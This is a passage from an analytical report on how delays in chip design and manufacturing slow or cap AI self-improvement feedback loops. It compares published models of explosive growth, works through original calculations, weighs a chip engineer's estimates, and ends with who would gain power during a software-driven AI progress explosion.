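The return is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. AI's share matters because doubling AI labour doubles only part of the effort. If higher output also pays for more chips and research, the left side of the condition gains another term, but none of the terms measures time.

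Suppose, for illustration, that the software term is 0.7 and the chip term is 0.4. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but the two terms add up to 1.1, so AI progress speeds up. The chip term is 0.4 whether a better chip takes three months or ten years to affect AI research.

The delays still determine how fast progress speeds up. If software improvements take three months to feed back and chip improvements take two years, the number of doublings of AI labour per year eventually grows by about 12% a year. If chips also took three months, it would grow by about 46% a year. With a software term of 0.7, the software loop can't accelerate alone, so acceleration depends on better chips. If the term were 1.1, acceleration would start without them, and better chips would only add to it later.

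### A date without a pipeline delay

Davidson and colleagues also run what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the approach as making the pace of progress depend on how efficient AI is at that moment. Every improvement therefore feeds back immediately, as if chips installed on the day of a discovery already benefited from it. But the first chips with a new design arrive a year or more later, so the simulated date is too early to the extent that it depends on better chips.

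The error may be small, because full automation of software research probably causes most of the acceleration in this scenario. But the scenario also includes 5% automation elsewhere, which suggests that the software loop may not become explosive on its own. If chips provide part of the additional acceleration, the date when growth becomes explosive depends on when they arrive.

### What a fixed delay does to steady growth

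A simple loop shows how much a pipeline delay reduces growth. The figures in the rest of this part are original calculations, not taken from a published model.

Suppose AI adds to its own computing power at a rate proportional to how much it has. If there is no delay, computing power grows at a constant rate, a. With a delay of T years, the improvements arriving in data centres today are ones that AI worked out T years ago, using the computing power it had then. If computing power grows at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gT). Hence:

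g = a × e^(−gT)

The growth rate is on both sides of the equation because faster growth makes the earlier stock smaller relative to today's. The equation can be solved by trial and error. With a = 1 and a delay of one year, g = 0.5 gives 0.61 on the right, which is higher than 0.5, and g = 0.6 gives 0.55, which is lower than 0.6. The solution is about 0.57.

| Growth rate with no delay | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
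|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1.6 times a year) | 0.35 (1.4 times a year) | 0.28 (1.3 times a year) |
| 1 (2.7 times a year) | 0.57 (1.8 times a year) | 0.43 (1.5 times a year) |
| 3 (20 times a year) | 1.05 (2.9 times a year) | 0.72 (2.0 times a year) |

A delay takes away a larger share of a faster loop's growth rate. With a one-year delay, the slowest loop in the table keeps 70% of its growth rate, while the fastest keeps 35%. The delay means that today's new chips reflect last year's work. That matters little in a slow loop, because AI had nearly as much computing power a year ago as it has today, but in a fast loop it had only a small fraction as much.

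This also means that better AI researchers speed up a delayed loop less than one without a delay. With a one-year delay, a would have to rise more than fivefold, from 2.7 to 14.8, to double the loop's growth rate from 1 to 2. Without the delay, doubling a would be enough.

No delay can bring the growth rate down to zero, however. If a is positive, so is g, even if T is ten years.

The table applies only to growth driven by AI's own feedback loop. Most of the recent growth in computing power came from higher spending and human engineers, so it doesn't depend on AI completing a round of the loop. The calculation also assumes that each improvement takes full effect as soon as the delay ends. In practice, the turnover lag slows the loop further.

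### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

In many models of AI progress, including the simulation above, growth becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord shows that a feedback loop with a fixed delay can't reach a singularity, however large the improvement in each round. Its growth rate can keep rising, but its level stays finite at every date.

Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In this model, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over the research behind it. The first doubling after that still takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

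Now suppose that one of the first two years is research and the other is manufacturing, and that AI speeds up only the research. The first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes 18 months, the third takes 15 months, and later ones approach one year. After four years, speed has doubled only twice. Ten doublings take about 12 years, of which less than two are research.

Solomonoff's researchers wait for each generation of chips before they begin the next, whereas real designers work on several generations at once. Overlapping generations can't produce a singularity either. With a one-year delay, the chips that arrive during the coming year depend on research from the past year. The AI that did this research had finite computing power, so it produced finite improvements. The same argument applies to every later year.

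The turnover lag can't keep growth finite in a model where chip quality goes to infinity, because the lag shrinks as new chips improve. Even with flat factory output, better chips double the installed base's total computing power sooner, and a large enough improvement could double it in a day. A one-year pipeline delay, by contrast, lasts a year even if the new chip is a million times better.

To see how much a one-year delay postpones growth, we can use a loop in which doubling computing power quadruples the yearly improvement. Computing power starts at 1 and was constant before that. The starting growth rate is set so that, without a delay, computing power reaches infinity after nine years.

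| Years from the start | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | infinite | 4.1 |
| 11 | – | 8.1 |
| 14 | – | 63 |

Without the delay, computing power reaches ten times its starting level after 8.1 years and a hundred times after 8.9 years. With a one-year delay, it takes about 11.5 and 14.4 years. The one-year delay postpones these levels by several years because each improvement contributes to the next, and the delay applies to each one. Growth still accelerates with the delay, from 36% in the tenth year to about 150% in the fourteenth.

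This model is much simpler than Davidson and colleagues', and the delay affects all of its growth. In their model, part of the growth comes from software, which can improve without new chips, so a one-year pipeline would probably postpone their six-year date by less than it does here.

For the first few years, the two columns are hard to tell apart. Ord likewise warns that rising growth rates are not evidence of a coming singularity. If an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up but never become infinite.

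The delay's more practical effect is that any particular level, such as a hundredfold increase, is reached later. Ruling out infinite growth matters less. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth, since chips, algorithms and available resources all have limits, and a model with a singularity can still describe a real process well for a while.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero in any kind of AI research. If this time reaches a minimum and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes a fast but steady exponential. It then slows as capability approaches a ceiling. For a loop that runs through chips, the minimum is at least the time it takes to make them, unless AI can keep shortening that time too.

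### One doubling in software and one in chips

The same delays apply to a single discovery. Suppose that on the same day, one research team finds a training method that doubles software efficiency and another finds a design that doubles the quality of new chips. The software team needs three months to train a model with its method, and the chip team needs 12 months to get its first chips running. The installed base of chips grows 2.3-fold a year, as Nvidia's did between 2019 and early 2025, and loses 20% a year.

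| Months after the discovery | Effect of the software | Effect of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 times | none |
| 12 | 2.00 times | none |
| 18 | 2.00 times | 1.40 times |
| 24 | 2.00 times | 1.64 times |
| 36 | 2.00 times | 1.87 times |

The table compares effective compute with what it would have been without the discovery. The chip figures from month 18 on come from the turnover formula, with time measured from when the first improved chips begin running.

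After three years the two discoveries have almost the same effect, but the software has been delivering its full gain for most of that time. The better chips provide 31% as much extra computing as the better software over the first two years, and 61% over three. The share rises quickly because the installed base is growing so fast that most of the computing in any three-year period happens near the end.

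The software team can also complete four three-month rounds before the first improved chip runs. If each round made software 19% more efficient, efficiency would double in that year, on top of the gain from the original discovery.

The chip figures depend on data centres continuing to expand. If companies bought chips only to replace retired ones, the chip discovery would raise the total by a factor of only 1.18 after 24 months and 1.33 after 36.

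Chip research may still be a good use of AI. The table is based on the assumption that both doublings are equally hard to achieve. If doubling the quality of chips takes much less research than doubling the efficiency of software, chip research may contribute more over several years. Large gains in software may also run out first. A company that expects to need more computing power in three years has reason to work on both chips and software now.

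### How other models treat the delay

Tom Davidson, the first author of the paper on explosive growth, built an earlier model that does include a pipeline delay. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) is mainly about how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights the tasks by what people earned from doing them in 2020.

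"Could automate" here means that AI can do the tasks and that there is enough computing power to run it in place of all the people who do them. If AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would not count as able to automate half of them. The speed of this transition therefore depends on the number and quality of the chips in use as well as on what the best model can do.

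Davidson's best guess for the delay between a chip design and its commercial release is one year, with a range of zero to two and a half years. The upper figure is roughly the time needed to build a new fab, and the lower figure applies to designs that existing production lines can print almost immediately. The one-year estimate averages improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't.

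Rubin took about a year to go from its first chips to production shipments, on an existing node. A delay of zero therefore seems too low, and one year is closer to the time for a new design alone than to an average that includes new fabs. With Davidson's upper figure of two and a half years, the chip discovery in the table would have no effect until month 30 and would reach 1.40 times at month 36.

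The model has no separate parameter for the time it takes to make the new chip in large numbers. Davidson has said that after the delay, it still takes months or years to make enough copies to account for a significant fraction of the world's computing power. He also agreed that any additional delay would make software more important relative to hardware.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, applies hardware progress only to new chips but has no pipeline delay, so new purchases start working immediately. Its chip stock loses 30% a year, rather than the 20% assumed in the comparison of software and chips above. While the stock is growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, this difference shortens the time to reach half the gain from better chips by less than a month.

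Epoch AI represents shortages and slow factory construction through adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive. Let x be the computing power that investors add in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. Then

cost ÷ list price of the whole stock = ((1 + kx)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × k)

Here k sets how soon the extra costs begin, and χ (chi) sets how steeply they rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. If χ is 3 and k is 1, adding new chips equal to half the existing stock costs about 1.6 times their list price. Adding an amount equal to the whole stock costs 2.3 times list price, and adding twice the stock costs 4.3 times.

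Adjustment costs affect a feedback loop differently from a delay. In *GATE*, investors can expand computing power as fast as they like if they pay enough, whereas with a pipeline delay they can't buy chips that haven't been made yet at any price. Epoch AI supports the model's steep adjustment costs with an estimate that a fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, but the model represents this time only as a higher price.

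The cost formula also reduces the benefit of better chips, because it depends on the computing power added rather than the number of chips. Suppose chips become ten times as good and investors spend the same amount as when they were adding half the stock each year. With the values above, they get only 3.8 times as much new computing power as before. Adjustment costs absorb the rest of the tenfold gain, as if making better chips required many more factories. This makes sense if buildings or power are scarce, but not if an existing fab can print the better design at the same rate, because the same number of chips would then provide ten times the computing power.

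### Models that hold hardware fixed

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) hold computing power constant in their baseline model. They ask whether AI could keep its own progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and human researchers. Later they add loops in which more capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more computing power. They mostly leave these loops out of their data analysis, partly for simplicity and partly because "larger economic feedback loops will be slower".

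Ord also holds computing power constant in one version of his equations, assuming that software improves much faster than the supply of chips grows. The long delays in hardware support this assumption over short periods, because an AI's discovery about chips can't help the software loop much in the year before a new chip design reaches data centres.

The assumption works best if the software loop is strong enough to accelerate on its own. A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it isn't yet. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For progress to accelerate without outside help, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Since coding agents came into use, the gain per point has been around 9%, or about 0.6 of the required gain. They stress that both the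 data and the model are very uncertain, and that the gain seems to be rising.

If 0.6 is about right, progress would accelerate only if the software loop got stronger or had help, some of which could come from better chips and the extra spending that AI pays for. With that help, progress could accelerate slowly, at a pace set largely by the hardware, but a model with fixed hardware would predict no acceleration. If the software loop gets above 1 alone, the same model would correctly predict acceleration but leave out the later boost from new chips.

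AI companies can also get around the delay for a while by using a larger share of their existing chips to run AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But the share can't exceed 100%, and chips that are running AI researchers can't be used for other work.

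One of those other uses is testing the researchers' ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If AI researchers need many experiments to make progress, adding more researchers without more chips will help less and less. The software loop would then weaken until more computing power arrived, so the delay in hardware would slow software progress too. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

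## Whether AI could shorten the delay

So far this report has assumed a fixed pipeline delay, such as one year. But AI that can do chip research could also work on shortening the delay. How much it could do so depends on how much of the delay is spent on thinking rather than on physical steps, such as etching a wafer.

Most of the time needed to produce a completely new chip goes to design. Suppose engineers need two years to design and verify it, then another year for test chips and the first production run. If AI did the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to about 14. If AI also made so few mistakes that the company could skip the test chips, that would save up to six more months. With instant, faultless design, the chip would take six months, as long as a batch of an existing chip takes now. AI could remove more than four-fifths of the time without changing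 anything in the factory, but the remaining six months are nearly all physical work.

### Why the physical steps might get faster too

Forethought expects AI to shorten the physical steps as well. Once a developer has used up the quick gains from software and from new designs on existing nodes, it has more reason to shorten the remaining delays, for example by inventing faster ways to build fabs. Developers would probably try, because companies already work to reduce their delays, as the faster installation of Rubin racks showed.

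Forethought also expects AI to take over software research before chip research. AI companies can collect data on their own researchers' work, but chip engineers work outside those companies. Chip engineers also do a wider range of tasks, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and need real hardware for their experiments. Even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day, it would improve its own software several times before the first new chips arrived. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it produces much better AI engineers before hardware progress depends on them. If the loop is too weak to accelerate alone, as Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate suggests it still is, chip factories get help from less capable AI.

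The argument also requires that it be physically possible to make chips much more quickly. Forethought points to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and with them the total computing power of their brains. If factories could make chips in a day, Forethought sees no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't double as fast as software. Effective compute might then double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Forethought presents this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast, and concedes that fly brains, unlike chips, can't run many kinds of software.

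Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which is about robots that build more robots, relies on a similar comparison with biology. One commenter called the paper "systematically too slow" and doubted that doubling times found in nature are the limit for machines. That may be right about what is eventually possible, but comparisons with flies don't show how many years of work it would take to invent a factory that makes chips in a day.

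### Three scenarios and the odds of acceleration

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible, without giving a probability for any of them.

In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs together are not enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only once AI and robots also build the factories. The delays keep progress at about its 2020–2024 pace at first, but eventually AI capability doubles within months or less.

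In the bumpy scenario, software improves very quickly, then slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. The hardware loops take over later and start fairly slowly.

In the rapid scenario, software improvements raise effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI can shorten the delays in chip technology and production, so the hardware loops are already fast when software progress begins to level off.

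All three scenarios end in very fast progress, but AI shortens the hardware delays before the software gains run out only in the rapid scenario. In the bumpy scenario, several years could pass between the software boom and the hardware boom.

Forethought also gives rough probabilities that each feedback loop, once AI does all the work in it, is strong enough for progress to accelerate.

| What AI has taken over | Alone | Together with the loops above it |
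|---|---|---|
| Software research | 50% | – |
| Chip technology research | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain these figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). For chips, they start from historical data suggesting that each doubling of research effort led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume is 60% of the effort, so they reduce five to three. They double this to six because better chips also allow more capable models. They lower it to about four because ideas get harder to find, and a little further because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its limits. An estimate above one means that progress would accelerate. For software, the estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

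The 65% looks low for an estimate near four, which suggests they don't trust the estimate much. They call the work a rough research note and are less confident than usual in its methods. The probabilities also leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower.

Davidson and colleagues add that the loops would tend to fail together, for example if extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent. The figures in the table fit this. If the software and chip loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them was strong enough alone would be 83%, but the table gives 75% for the pair.

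None of these percentages depends on the delay.

### A chip engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States expects much less. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the engineer imagines that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow, then judges which stages of chip manufacturing it could speed up.

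| Stage | Time it takes now | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an extreme-ultraviolet machine | 12–18 months from the order, including 7–9 to assemble it and set it up | design and planning | grinding the optics, assembly, calibration |
| Building a fab | 18–38 months | scheduling, which saves 3–6 months | concrete, steel, installing the machines |
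| Raising the yield on a new node | 1–2 years | finding the causes of defects | running wafers, which can take months each time |
| Testing new equipment | weeks or months | planning around the tests | waiting for faults that appear only with use |

The engineer concludes that the AI would make chip manufacturing grow only 20–30% faster over the next two to three years. Leading-edge capacity would grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%. After three years, the world would have 8–11% more leading-edge capacity than without the AI.

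The engineer thinks humanoid robots would hardly shorten the delay. Machines already do nearly everything in a leading-edge fab except maintenance and repairs, and a fab would test robots for months before trusting them with equipment that costs $300 million. Training more technicians would be quicker, since entry-level courses take 8–10 weeks.

The post's strongest argument is about yield, the engineer's own field. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350, and no one understands all the interactions well enough to simulate them. Some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and the sensors may miss the signal that would explain them. AI can analyse each batch much faster than people can, but the fab still has to make the batch first.

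The engineer is 70–80% confident in the list of bottlenecks but calls the headline figure of 20–30% ultimately a guess, and doesn't derive it from the times for each stage. The post gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another, and only the yearly figure is plausible. The engineer used an AI model heavily for research and writing, and LessWrong has put its notice against such work at the top of the page.

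The estimate is also about how many chips factories can make. The engineer treats better chip designs as a separate question and accepts that software alone might produce an explosion in under a year.

### Where the two sides disagree

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that letting AI direct human workers would increase physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, organisations three times as well run, and twice as many people in manual jobs. This doesn't directly contradict the engineer's figure, because it describes a level that the whole economy might reach, while the engineer's figure covers two or three years of growth in one industry. Fabs also have less to gain from these changes than most workplaces, because they are already highly automated and closely managed.

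Both sides agree that AI could do the thinking far faster and that the physical steps are slow today, but they disagree about whether enough good engineering can replace those steps with fast ones. The engineer assumes roughly today's manufacturing methods. Forethought expects AI to find better methods in its rapid scenario, which assumes that a millionfold software gain has already happened.

The engineer lists developments that would count as evidence for the other side. They include simulations that predict yield without real wafers, a way to make chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines, concrete that hardens in hours, and a rise in ASML's output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The rapid scenario needs advances of about this size.

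If a wafer goes through 2,000 steps in three months, each step takes about 65 minutes on average, including the wait for a free machine. Fabs can already finish a few urgent wafers faster by letting them skip the queues, and better scheduling might save time for the rest. But to finish a wafer in a day, the fab would have to complete a step every 43 seconds, so reaching that speed would almost certainly require a different process with far fewer steps.

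A faster chipmaking process would itself be embodied progress, because it would require new machines. Even if AI designed machines that could make a chip in a week, someone would still have to build them with today's tools, install them in a fab and raise the yield. On the engineer's figures, that takes a year or more even with AI doing all the planning. A software explosion that lasts only months would probably be over before the first such fab opened. This counts against the rapid scenario, at least the part where hardware speeds up before software slows down, but not against much shorter delays later on.

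For the first few years, the engineer's view of the factory is safer to rely on. The pipeline delay could still fall a lot in that time, because AI can speed up design and reduce the number of test runs. Cutting the delay to well below half a year would require new manufacturing methods, and nobody has good evidence on how soon AI could supply them.

### How much a shrinking delay would change

A fixed delay rules out infinite growth. A delay that keeps shrinking might not, as the following original calculation shows.

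Suppose the first round of the chip-technology loop takes one year, and each round makes the next one 20% shorter. The second takes 0.8 years, the third 0.64, and so on. All the rounds together, however many there are, take

length of the first round ÷ share by which each round shortens the next = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years

If every round takes at least some minimum time, the five-year limit no longer applies. The table shows how many years a given number of rounds would take.

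| Rounds | Always one year | 20% shorter each time | Same, but at least 3 months | Same, but at least 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 21.0 |

A minimum of three months makes almost no difference to the first ten rounds, since rounds only get that short after the seventh. If each round doubled the quality of new chips, ten rounds would make them about a thousand times as good. The minimum matters more if it is six months, roughly the time that fabs, packaging plants and data centres need for one batch today.

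The five-year limit holds only if rounds keep getting 20% shorter forever. The twentieth round would have to take five days and the thirtieth 14 hours, including the time to make and install the chips. If each round were only 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 20 years.

Even if the delay shrinks towards zero with each round, the total time may have no limit. If the rounds took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would eventually pass any number of years. The percentage cut has to hold up round after round, and it probably wouldn't, because engineers would remove the easiest delays first.

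Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar point from a different model. In this model, R compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If R is above 1, small improvements grow as they go round the loop. With a fixed delay of τ (tau) years, the rate at which they grow can't exceed

ln R ÷ τ

even if the amount of research is unlimited. With R = 1.2 and a one-year delay, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% a year. With a three-month delay it can slightly more than double each year. Once AI does plenty of research, a shorter delay therefore helps more than further research does. But if ideas become so hard to find that R drops below 1, improvements fade however short the delay is.

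### More computing power without faster factories

Companies can also get round the delay without speeding up fabs, for example by giving AI chips a larger share of the wafers that fabs already process. The four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs. If their share rose to 40%, fabs could make 3.3 times as many AI processors with the same machines, and at 100% they could make about eight times as many. For a chip already in production on the same node, the extra output would reach data centres in about half a year.

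In practice the gain would be smaller and slower. Phone makers have contracts with TSMC, and some of their wafers are on nodes that AI chips don't use. AI chips already use nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so memory makers would have to convert lines that make ordinary memory, and TSMC would have to build more packaging lines. Phones and computers would also cost more.

This shift is already under way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while the engineer's figure for growth in leading-edge capacity is 14% a year. Dean puts the improvement in computing power per unit of chip area at 1.35 times a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.35 and by 1.14 leaves a factor of about 1.6 a year, which must come mostly from AI chips taking a larger share of wafers. At that rate, a 12% share would reach 100%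 in a little over four years, and reallocation could then add no further growth. Dean expected its effect to weaken sooner, with growth in AI chip production falling from 1.65 to around 1.25 times a year after 2027 as wafers ran short.

AI could also design chips that existing production lines can print. Dean expects this to help only a little at first, even though the forecast accompanies a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027, the average new chip will be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times without automated design, a gain of about 9%. Most of that gain would come from chips specialised for running finished models. Dean assumes that AI companies will use most of their automated researchers on other things.

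Specialised chips are risky when software changes quickly, because a chip designed around this year's algorithms may arrive a year later, after the algorithms have changed. A general-purpose chip is less affected by such changes, so faster software progress may push designers away from the most specialised chips.

Better software can get more from old chips almost at once. Dean assumes that chips do useful work at 40% of their peak rate during training. If better software raised that to 80%, each chip running it would do twice the work. The most that raising this percentage could ever gain is a factor of 2.5, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak rate. That limit doesn't apply to gains from algorithms that need fewer operations.

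An individual AI company can also take chips from other users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power, so they could expand three- to fivefold without any new chips if they outbid everyone else. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their shares rapidly over the next few years, and thinks that growth after that would require an economic transformation.

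### Who gains while the delay lasts

Until new chips arrive, developers can use only the ones already in data centres. Forethought concludes that a software explosion would favour whoever owns the most chips and starts with the best algorithms. The United States has most of both, so the explosion would probably happen there. If the leader got far enough ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company.

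Forethought expects the chip supply chain, and therefore Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, to gain influence once progress depends on new chips. If progress also needs new mines, power stations and factories, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, also gain influence.

The claim about owners doesn't fit today's industry well, because the companies with the best algorithms mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use rented capacity. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google owns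 chips and has a leading AI lab, Google DeepMind, but the lab can't use much of Google's computing power because the company rents it out or needs it for other services.

Whether the tenant or the owner has more bargaining power depends on how long the explosion lasts compared with the rental contract. OpenAI's contracts are mostly long. If a software explosion takes six months and the contract has three years left, the tenant keeps its chips throughout, at the price already agreed. The owner could break the contract and switch the machines off, and a court might not rule until the explosion was over. But the owner would lose a huge customer, and its government might step in.

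If progress takes years, as in the gradual and bumpy scenarios, the contracts expire during that time. The owner can then raise the rent, ask for a stake in the company renting the chips, or keep them for its own AI. Forethought's claim about owners is therefore more convincing for a slow explosion than for a fast one, in which the right to use the chips matters more than owning them.

AI companies seem to recognize the risk of renting computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But ownership changes slowly, and Dean forecast that at the end of 2027 the leading AI company would use about 20% of the world's AI computing power and own only about 6%.

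Chip suppliers already have some of the influence that Forethought expects them to gain. Nvidia can't supply all the chips its customers want, so it can decide who waits. But suppliers don't have this influence over chips they have already sold. A company that orders more chips on the first day of a software explosion will get them about six months later at best, and by then a rival that already had enough may be too far ahead to catch.
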